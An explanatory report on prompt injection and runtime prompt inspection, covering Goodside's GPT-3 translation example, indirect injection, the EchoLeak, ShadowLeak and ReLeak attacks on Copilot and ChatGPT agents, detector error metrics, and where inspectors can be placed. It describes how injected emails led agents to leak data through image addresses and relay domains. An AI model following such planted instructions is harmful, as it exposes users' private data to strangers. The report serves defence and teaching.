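# Prompt injection and runtime prompt inspection in AI applications

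## What prompt injection is and what an inspector does

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program trained to generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker plants instructions in text the model reads to make it do something the developer or user did not intend. The model might give a false summary of a web page, or forward private email if the software lets it send messages. Runtime prompt inspection is a defence in which a separate program examines text on its way to the model while the application runs, and decides whether to allow, flag or block it.

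In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded incidents. OWASP acknowledged that the attack would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to the effort security teams already put into blocking injections. That is plausible but hard to check, since blocked attacks seldom reach public databases.

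### How an application assembles a prompt

The user of an AI application sees only part of the prompt, which is everything the model reads. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the prompt as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the task and its rules; u is the user's message; and d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat d only as material to work on.

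*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an application for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and each candidate's CV follows as data. If a candidate has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to approve it, the model may treat that text as an instruction and approve the CV.

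Applications usually join these parts by pasting them end to end. *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the developer Simon Willison (2025), describes how this works in a common design called retrieval-augmented generation. The application searches a collection for fragments relevant to the user's question, pastes the fragments and the question into one prompt, and sends it to the model. Willison also describes a demonstration chatbot that a programmer built on the documentation of Willison's own software. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it answered in the character of a gerbil. The search had fetched release notes that included, as a usage example, an instruction to play a witty gerbil, and the model followed it even though nobody had intended an attack.

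The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by an integer. Developers use tags to label one stretch as the developer's message and another as a tool's output, and AI companies train their models to rank the sources. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several companies' documents into a scale of authority. The model maker's own rules rank highest, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool results and text that a user quotes inside a message have no authority.

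Models are trained to follow this ranking, but nothing enforces it, so a sentence in a CV can still override the developer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give a lower-priority request more weight than the privileged instruction it conflicts with. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by a passage's style than by its tag. Better training helps. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with extra training on ranking its instructions resisted injections better than the original on two benchmarks. Clear marking also helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

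### The translation example and the origin of the name

In the best-known demonstration, from September 2022, Riley Goodside, who was posting his experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 on Twitter, gave the model a two-part prompt. The first part was an instruction to translate the text that followed from English into French. That text was another English instruction, to disregard the request above and give a certain mocking phrase as the translation. GPT-3 answered with the mocking phrase.

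The correct output was a French translation of the whole sentence, including the instruction. But both parts of the prompt are English imperatives, and nothing in plain text marks which is the task and which is the text to translate. Goodside then expanded the developer's part to warn that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and to insist that the model keep translating. GPT-3 gave the mocking phrase again. The warning was in the same run of text as the attack, so it was only one more sentence influencing the output.

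The day after Goodside's first post, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced the example and proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name. The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison popularized it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says that the company had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and received a confirmation within half an hour, and that it published its account on 22 September, after Goodside's posts had made the matter public. This is Preamble's own account, but Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and credits Jon Cefalu with the May report.

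### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's example is a direct injection because the user types the hostile text into the application's input field. The user is the attacker, and the application and its developer are the targets.

In indirect injection, a third party with no access to the application writes text that the application later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on applications they built themselves. They classified the routes by how the text gets in. An attacker can leave it on a web page, in a code repository or in a document for a search to fetch, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mailbox. Users can also bring it in themselves by copying text from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot.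 Here the user is the victim and may never see the injected text, since Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat read text that was invisible to a person viewing the page.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by producing content it was trained to refuse. Writers often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, but Willison calls an attack prompt injection only when someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar distinction. They define a jailbreak by its goal and its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to use attacker text to override the instructions of an application or a user. Some attacks are both. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks no safety rule. Persuading a model with no system prompt to produce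 forbidden content is only a jailbreak, because there is no application prompt to inject text into.

The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters to anyone building or buying an inspector. Willison warns about products that are sold as injection detectors but trained on jailbreaks. Such a product may well block a request for a napalm recipe but allow a polite email that asks the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The email contains no harmful words, but it is an attack because it came from a stranger and the assistant can act on it.

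How much harm an injection does depends on what the model can do. A translation tool tricked into talking like a pirate hurts nobody. Injection becomes dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools. The injected text can then trigger a tool call, which is a request from the model for other software to carry out an action.

### Why SQL injection had a cure

The name refers to SQL injection, an older attack on websites that query their databases in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build each query by inserting the visitor's input directly into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the site expects a name can then change the command, and perhaps delete a table of users. The translation prompt has the same flaw, because it also puts trusted instructions and untrusted text in one string.

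The cure is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the visitor's text as a value for the gap. It therefore compares whatever the visitor typed with the stored usernames and never runs it as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this method solved SQL injection, not any improvement in recognising malicious queries. That casts some doubt on prompt inspection, which tries to recognise malicious text.

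In 2022 Willison hoped for the same fix, in which GPT-3 would take one parameter for instructions and another for data, and treat the two differently. A reader, Niel Thiart, told him that one of OpenAI's editing models already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the language model architecture of the time.

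The obstacle is that English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from values. A parser can determine whether each character of a SQL query belongs to the command or to a value. Language models, however, are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. As David C puts it, a language model doesn't distinguish internally between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers may not even want a complete separation, since a user may ask an agent to open a file and carry out the steps in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a policy fine-grained enough for such cases must first find the new instructions in the data and then decide whether the agent should follow them.

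Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. StruQ, as *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) summarises it, puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instruction channel, which is difficult for developers who rent a closed model and cannot retrain it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents data. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word normally has the same embedding whether it occurs in a command or in a document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so the two differ from the model's first layer. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned ordinary models on the same examples, using special tokens and a written explanation to mark the instructions and the data. Averaged across the models,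 the share of indirect injections that succeeded was 14.7% without the rotation and 4.9% with it on one set of text tasks, and 45.6% and 28.1% on a different benchmark. The experiment used fairly small models without any safety training, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial products. ASIDE made injections less likely to succeed, but it did not prevent them the way a parameterised query prevents SQL injection.

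*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models where instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces their separation. The proof does not cover other designs, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

Even a perfect boundary would not solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example through the values it passes to a tool. An invoice with a fraudster's account number contains no instruction, but an agent that pays it has still been deceived. David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, and doubts that anyone can fix the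 confusion. Defenders are left to make attacks less likely to succeed and to limit the damage when they do. Inspection mainly helps with the first.

### One CV through an inspector

An inspector searches the combined instructions and data for attacks, rather than trying to keep the two apart. Suppose the recruiters' application has an inspector and receives a CV with a hidden instruction.

The inspector first captures the text the model will receive, so it has to sit after the step that extracts text from the file and before the model. A recruiter looking at the page sees nothing odd, but the extracted text contains the hidden sentence. A good inspector also records where each piece of text came from. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* treats the prompt as segments of differing priority for this reason, and notes that general guardrail frameworks do not track this authority unless the developer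 designs it in.

The inspector then normalises the text. The same words can arrive in different character encodings or wrapped in formatting code, so the inspector converts them to a standard form to let the next step assess the wording alone. It should also keep the original, which can show whether an applicant has made any text invisible, because hidden text is suspicious whatever it says.

The detector, the component that judges whether a text contains an injection, then gives the CV a score, say between 0 and 1. A detector can be as simple as a list of forbidden phrases, but David C advises being wary of such lists because an attacker can reword an attack without limit. Most serious detectors are trained models. In his first post on the subject, Willison pointed out that a language model used to look for injections must also read the hostile text, which can contain instructions for the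 detector. A small classifier that can only output a score gives an attacker less to subvert, although it can still be wrong.

Many detectors accept only a limited length of text, so the inspector splits a long document into passages, scores each one and takes the highest score. This makes false alarms more likely as documents get longer. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that a harmless document of 20 passages raises an alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

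Suppose the CV scores 0.93. The inspector compares this with a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. An operator may set two thresholds, such as 0.6 for flagging a text and 0.9 for blocking it. With these settings, the model never receives this CV. If the CV had scored 0.7, the application might have shown it to a person instead. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.93 does not mean that 93 in 100 such texts are attacks unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. Blocking can also harm honest applicants. For example, an applicant who works in computer security could lose her chance of an interview because her CV quotes an injection she discovered.

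Finally, the inspector logs the text, the score and the decision. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output along with its use of tools. An attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones.

The CV is only one place to look. An inspector can examine:

- User input, where direct injections arrive. Everything here is an instruction, so the detector has to pick out the ones that conflict with the developer's rules.
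- Retrieved content, such as web pages, emails and files. An instruction here deserves more suspicion, but recipes and manuals consist of instructions, and colleagues ask each other by email to forward things.
- Tool results, which in an agent go back into the prompt after every step. One inspection at the start of a task misses them.
- The model's output, for signs that an injection has already worked, such as confidential text in an answer to a stranger.
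- Proposed actions. A check on a tool call need not recognise the attack at all. It can ask whether the recruiter's task gives any reason to send an email to an unknown address.

### Counting the errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses attacks and it raises false alarms. Suppose a tester runs one on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 contain injections, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
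| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, 90 out of 108, or about 83%.

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the 18 false alarms divided by all the harmless inputs, so it measures how often the inspector gets in the way of ordinary users. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which is what the person reading the alarms sees. For the same detector, precision falls as attacks become a smaller share of the traffic. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide because a detector that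 never flagged anything would still score 90%, compared with 97.2% for this one.

A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but flags more harmless inputs. Suppose the tester lowers it and the detector flags 96 of the attacks and 63 of the harmless inputs. Recall rises to 96%, the false-positive rate rises to 7%, and precision drops to about 60%. Whether catching six more attacks is worth 45 more false alarms depends on what the model behind the inspector can do and who has to deal with the alarms. Recall alone is nearly meaningless, since any detector reaches 100% if the threshold is low enough to flag everything.

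Recall is also an average over the attacks the tester happened to collect. An attacker needs only one that gets through, and can choose it, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security. This is a strong objection to relying on a detector alone, but it is weaker when the model behind the detector has few powers and an occasional miss does little harm.

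## The 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose an organisation's internal data. Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email got past Copilot's existing detector for injected instructions. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

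Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) is a detailed case study of the flaw. They worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so some of their conclusions about Microsoft's private filters are inferences.

### What Copilot could read

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation and searches the emails, files and chats that the user has permission to open. Microsoft's documentation presents this permission check as a limit on the damage from an injection, since an attacker can reach only what the user can reach. A finance director or company lawyer can still reach a great deal of data. According to Aim Security's FAQ page, *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's data, and details it loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Cybersecurity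 Dive lists OneDrive and SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the data at risk.

The attacker had no account in the organisation and could not question Copilot directly, but anyone can email an employee. Microsoft's search could then index the email with the rest of the mailbox and pass it to Copilot as material for an answer. The permission check did not block the email because employees may read their own mail. It does not check who wrote a text, which is what matters for an injection.

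EchoLeak is known as a "zero-click" attack, but it still required someone to use Copilot. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the email enters the prompt when an employee asks Copilot something during normal work and the search retrieves it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, described Copilot as scanning emails in the background. Reddy and Gujral's account fits better with how retrieval works, and it means that an attacker would have had to wait for a question to which the email seemed relevant.

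### The safeguards it passed

The organisation's ordinary mail filter came first. Reddy and Gujral assume that it delivered the email, which was plain text with no malicious attachment.

Microsoft's own detector came next. It is a classifier trained to recognise indirect injection, which Microsoft calls a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. It does the same job as the inspector in the recruiters' application. It did not catch this attack, though Reddy and Gujral expect that it would have caught a crude one.

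Two more safeguards dealt with Copilot's output. Copilot could not send email on its own, but an attacker could use a web address to get data out. If someone adds text to the end of an address, the site's owner receives that text when a browser requests the page. Copilot therefore had a filter that removed outside links from its answers. It also had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images and other content. The filter missed some forms of link, and the approved domains included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Because the application loaded images automatically, the data could leave as soon as the answer appeared on the employee's screen.

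The gaps in the output safeguards were ordinary software bugs. Engineers can list the forms a link may take, or remove a relay from a list of approved domains, and then test whether the gap is closed. They cannot test in the same way whether a classifier will recognise every injection.

### Three conditions for a leak

In general terms, EchoLeak worked because untrusted text entered the prompt, the model could access private data, and there was a way to send that data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack down in nearly the same way, but counts the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text as a separate factor.

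The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on another company's product. Researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could also browse the web. The agent read the email, collected private data from the inbox and sent it to the attacker's address. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers or network.

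Data can leak only if all three conditions hold, so a defender needs to remove only one. The changes below draw on Reddy and Gujral's proposals.

| Condition | How EchoLeak met it | A change that would have stopped the leak | What the change costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted text enters | The search retrieved a stranger's email | Leave outside email out of answers unless the user asks for it | Copilot overlooks useful messages from customers and suppliers |
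| Private data is in reach | The model had the email and internal data in one context | Keep outside text and internal data, including the chat history, in separate prompts | Copilot cannot compare a supplier's offer with an internal budget in one answer |
| A route out exists | The application fetched an image from an address that contained the data | Load images only from approved servers, none of which will relay a request | Answers cannot show images from other sites |

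None of these changes requires anyone to recognise an attack. A better detector could also have removed the first condition, but only for the emails it recognised. Closing the route out is probably the least disruptive of the three, since few people use an office assistant to look at images from unknown websites. It would not stop the injection itself, so the email could still have made Copilot give the employee a false answer.

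Reddy and Gujral also compared eight defences with the steps of the attack. They expect four to stop the zero-click leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a controlled relay for images, and human approval when outside content is involved. The first three restrict how data can leave. The comparison is theoretical. One sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

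The comparison also seems to contradict the rest of the paper on one point. It marks a default of using only internal sources as failing to stop the leak, but the text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters the prompt. The default may be marked as failing because it would not protect users who then asked Copilot to include outside email.

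### Disclosure, severity and repair

Gruss told Goldman that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and then reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May, and Reddy and Gujral say the fix was completed that month. Gruss called the five months it took to resolve the issue "on the (very) high side", and attributed the delay partly to the problem being new, so that Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it. Aim Labs and Microsoft both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

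Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, according to the record reproduced by GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Both judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, without an account or any action by the victim, and cause a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, but the database's assessors judged that it could do neither. The scores measure the flaw's severity, not how often the detector fails.

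Microsoft's advisory said the issue had been fully addressed and customers did not need to do anything, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so there was no update to install. A spokesperson said Aim's report had allowed Microsoft to address the problem before it affected customers. An assessment in the record by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation, and Gruss said there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer.

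Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a victim would have noticed at most a broken image, and the attack included a command to Copilot not to reveal where its instructions came from. Microsoft could more easily look for earlier attacks, because the final request passed through one of its own services.

### One miss and the miss rate

EchoLeak proves that a detector in a widely used product from a well-resourced company let through an injection that could have exposed confidential data. It does not show the detector's recall, because Aim Labs published one successful attack, which could have gotten past a detector that misses half of all attacks or one that misses one in a thousand.

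Even a very good detector will probably miss something if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attack has an independent 1% chance of getting through. If an attacker sends 100 different ones, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who revises each attempt after seeing the last one fail should do better. A team that studied Copilot for three months was therefore likely to find a way past the classifier even if its recall was high.

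The case also provides no evidence about false alarms. Business emails often contain polite requests to find a document or summarise a project, and a threshold low enough to catch the EchoLeak email might also have blocked many of them. Estimating the rate of missed attacks or false alarms requires a large set of labelled texts. Microsoft collected attacks on that scale through LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which more than 800 participants tried to get injections past a set of defences, and released over 370,000 of their prompts.

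Some descriptions of EchoLeak are overstated. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, but the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. Aim Security makes a narrower claim, that this was the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product that did not depend on specific user behaviour or limit which data could leak. Aim Security, which had a guardrail product to sell, also says that existing public guardrails do not stop this kind of attack and offers its own as the remedy. Its page gives no detection rates for that product or for competing ones.

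### Microsoft's layers

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described how it defends against indirect injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting indirect injection deterministically is still an open research problem.

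Two of its layers are probabilistic. The first is meant to keep the model from following instructions in outside text. Microsoft writes careful system prompts and uses Spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character throughout it, or encoding it. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The second layer detects injections with Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages.

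The remaining layer limits the damage. Administrators can use sensitivity labels to keep certain files away from Copilot, Microsoft blocks known routes for taking data out, and some actions need the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". This is sensible because its detector is fallible. Inspection then has a smaller role, as one way to reduce the number of attacks that the other defences must withstand.

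EchoLeak got through several layers of defense, so adding layers does not automatically make a system safe. Layers help less when they fail on the same attacks. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but as many as 10% could when the detectors learned from similar examples and miss the same attacks. A rule about where data may go complements a detector better than a second detector would, because clever wording in an email does not change the rule.

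Microsoft has since added one defence of each type, as described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). A new detector in its email security service looks for injections in messages before they reach the mailbox and quarantines any it finds as phishing. Microsoft released it in public preview in July 2026 and planned a general release in early September, for customers with the more expensive version of the service. A new data-loss-prevention rule stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. The rule also covers messages already in the mailbox, and it does not depend on identifying a message as malicious. Aim Security had said in 2025 that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email, but it did not report testing that setting against EchoLeak. Microsoft also sells network-level inspection as part of its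 Entra products.

On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three got past Copilot's injection defences, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), and the researchers complained that "too little progress has been made". Each began with an email the victim did not need to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks using them.

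ReLeak is further evidence that skilled researchers can get past Microsoft's detectors, though it gives no miss rate either. It also exposed a weakness in the deterministic defences. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Such a rule protects data only if it works as designed and covers every route out, and a new feature in the assistant can add a route.

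## Microsoft Entra's network inspection and the case for a new control

Microsoft could put a detector inside Copilot because it runs Copilot. A company whose staff use ChatGPT or Claude cannot do this, because the model and the software around it run on another firm's servers. Microsoft sells these companies a tool that inspects prompts on the network, between the employee and the chatbot. The tool is part of Entra, Microsoft's family of products for controlling access to a company's systems. Microsoft says it extends Prompt Shields, the classifier described in the last section, to the network layer. It was called Prompt Shield in preview and is now called Prompt Injection Protection.

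### From the laptop to the chatbot

When a recruiter types a question into ChatGPT on a work laptop, the browser encrypts the message with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, so only the receiving server can read it. *Microsoft Entra Global Secure Access* (Müller, 2026) explains how an administrator can place an inspection point between the browser and the server.

The administrator installs the Global Secure Access client on the laptop to send its internet traffic through Microsoft's network service. The service decrypts the traffic, a step called TLS inspection. To do this, it answers the browser in ChatGPT's place with a certificate it has made for the purpose. The browser would normally reject this certificate as a forgery, but it accepts it because the administrator has also installed a root certificate that makes the laptop trust whatever the service signs. The service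 can then read the message. If it lets the message through, it encrypts it again before sending it to OpenAI.

A company can supply its own certificate for this, or use one that Microsoft manages and avoid running its own certificate authority. Microsoft added the managed option to its instructions in August 2026, according to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), a record of changes to the documentation. Müller also tells the administrator to turn off QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic, so that browsers fall back to a connection the service can intercept.

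The decrypted message is in JSON, a format made up of labelled fields. One field contains the recruiter's question, and others contain identifiers and settings. The inspector needs a rule for finding the right field, which Microsoft calls a "conversation scheme". The documentation for the preview lists ready-made schemes for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Llama, Mistral, Cohere, Pi and Qwen. For any other application that uses JSON, the administrator enters the address that receives the prompts and the path to the field.

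Finding the field can be hard. Cloudflare, which sells a competing product, says that chatbots often use undocumented, private interfaces and that this makes their conversations very hard for existing security tools to inspect. If a chatbot's maker moves the text to a different field, the inspector could keep running normally but read the wrong content until somebody notices and updates the scheme.

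The service runs the extracted text through the classifier and, depending on the result, blocks the request or passes it on. The administrator chooses which employees this applies to using Conditional Access, the system of rules that decides who may sign in to what. The Generative AI Insights report shows the prompts that the service detected and blocked.

### Gaps in the coverage

The feature requires Windows machines that belong to the company's Entra directory, according to the same Microsoft page that advertises it as working across "any device, browser, or application". Müller listed that requirement again in October 2026. The feature therefore cannot inspect prompts that a recruiter sends to ChatGPT from a private phone. Nair stresses in *How to Protect Generative AI Apps from Prompt Injection* that the protection works only if the traffic flows through the service.

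The preview documentation gives four further limits:

- The inspector reads text prompts and ignores files.
- It handles only applications that send JSON, which at that stage excluded Google's Gemini. Nair's list of supported services includes Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, so Microsoft seems to have closed this gap.
- It supports prompts of up to 10,000 characters and truncates anything longer.
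- Once the system reaches its rate limit for scanning, it blocks the requests that follow.

The limit on files matters most for the recruiter. If she uploads a candidate's CV that contains a hidden instruction, the inspector does not examine the file, although it would examine the same text if she pasted it into the chat. Because of the length limit, the classifier probably examines only the first 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 English words. Most CVs would fit within that limit, but many contracts would be too long.

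Engineers call blocking at the rate limit "failing closed". A service that failed open would let prompts through unexamined whenever it was overloaded, and an attacker could try to cause the overload. Failing closed avoids this, but heavy legitimate use could lock staff out of their chatbots. Microsoft advises administrators to give the exact address and field for custom applications so that the service doesn't scan more than it needs to.

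The documentation gives neither a recall nor a false-positive rate. A buyer would have to measure both on its own traffic.

The network inspector examines what employees type, but employees are seldom the attackers in the cases that worry security teams. An employee who injects instructions into ChatGPT is tampering with OpenAI's product. The employer may want to forbid this, but it puts little of the employer's data at risk. Inspection makes more sense in front of the company's own applications, such as an internal assistant that an employee might try to manipulate into revealing colleagues' salaries. The inspector catches an indirect injection only if an employee happens to paste it into the prompt.

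In November 2026, Jain and Garg announced prompt injection protection for Azure Firewall, which Microsoft sells to its cloud customers, in *Secure AI. Secure with AI. Introducing the next chapter of Azure Firewall*. Like Microsoft's earlier product, it relies on Prompt Shields, which they describe as more than 25 AI models assessing each prompt in parallel, and it is starting with injections in user prompts.

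### Four places to put an inspector

Suppose the recruiter now asks ChatGPT to look at a candidate's personal website, which contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The recruiter's message contains only a harmless request and the site's address. OpenAI's servers fetch the page, add its text to the prompt, and send the answer back to the laptop. The hidden instruction travels from the candidate's web host to OpenAI without crossing the employer's network.

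An inspector on the company network therefore misses this attack, however good its detector is. If it also examines replies, it might detect a consequence, such as a suspicious link in the answer. Cloudflare says its product captures both prompts and replies. The advantage of inspecting at the network is that one installation covers many chatbots that the company neither built nor controls.

The **edge of a website** is the layer of servers that visitors connect through. Companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly run these servers for their customers and already filter ordinary web attacks there. If the employer has a chatbot on its careers page, an inspector at the edge can examine every message from the public before it reaches the application. These visitors are strangers, so direct injection is a more serious threat here than it is among employees. But the inspector examines each message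 before the application adds the system prompt, documents from the company's database and tool results. It can inspect those only if the application also sends its calls to the model through the same provider. In the example of the candidate's website, the traffic doesn't pass through the edge of the employer's site.

An inspector can also be **code inside the application**. Arcjet, for example, sells a security library that developers call from their own programs. The developer can pass the library each piece of text along with its origin and the user's identity, so it can treat an email from a stranger more strictly than a message from a manager. It can check tool results after every step, and proposed actions before the application carries them out. If the recruiters' application fetches the candidate's page itself, the library can examine the page before the model reads it, but if a search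 tool on the provider's servers fetches the page, the model may read it first. The developer also has to remember to call the library everywhere text enters the application, and a company cannot add code to a chatbot that someone else runs.

Of these places, only the **model provider's service** lets an inspector reliably see pages that the provider's servers fetch. Providers do inspect content there. Google describes classifiers that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files when a user asks Gemini about them. For companies that rent models through its Azure cloud, Microsoft offers a monitoring plan that uses Prompt Shields to examine user prompts, outside data and the results of tool calls, and raises alerts.

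| Place | What it can see | What it cannot see | Pages the provider fetches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company network | Messages from staff to many outside chatbots, and the replies | Traffic from other devices; text added on the provider's servers | No |
| Edge of a website | Messages from the public to the site's chatbot, and the replies | The system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results that the application adds later | No |
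| Code inside the application | Whatever the developer passes to it, with its origin and the user's identity | Routes the developer overlooked; chatbots that other firms run | Only if the provider hands over the text before the model reads it |
| Model provider's service | The whole prompt, including fetched pages and results from tools | The customer's business rules, such as which suppliers it normally pays | Yes |

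The provider has the most complete view, but that does not make its detector accurate. Copilot's classifier had this view when it missed EchoLeak. The provider also knows less than the customer about the customer's work. It can see that an agent is about to send a spreadsheet to an outside address, but only the customer knows whether the address belongs to its accountant. The customer usually has to rely on the provider's own claims about how well the filter works.

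Where a company can inspect prompts depends largely on what it owns. A company that only uses other firms' chatbots can inspect traffic on the network or use whatever the provider offers. A company that builds an agent can inspect prompts in its own code, and should probably start there, because the retrieved text, its origin and the proposed action are all available in that code.

### Why companies want inspection while the application runs

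Older firewalls look for patterns from known attacks, such as database code in a name field, but a prompt injection is written in ordinary language. In an example from a post on Microsoft's community site, a customer-service bot gives away an internal discount code while the web firewall detects only text, the gateway logs a normal request and the login works. However, the attacker uses a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions, which a simple word list would catch. A polite email asking for sales figures is a stronger example, because no word list would catch it.

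Another reason for runtime inspection is that an application will read emails and web pages that do not exist when developers test it. Microsoft (2026) makes this argument for moving from threat modelling, in which designers try to anticipate attacks, to detecting abuse in operation. Testing can still show that an application resists a certain kind of attack, but not that the content it later reads will be free of attacks.

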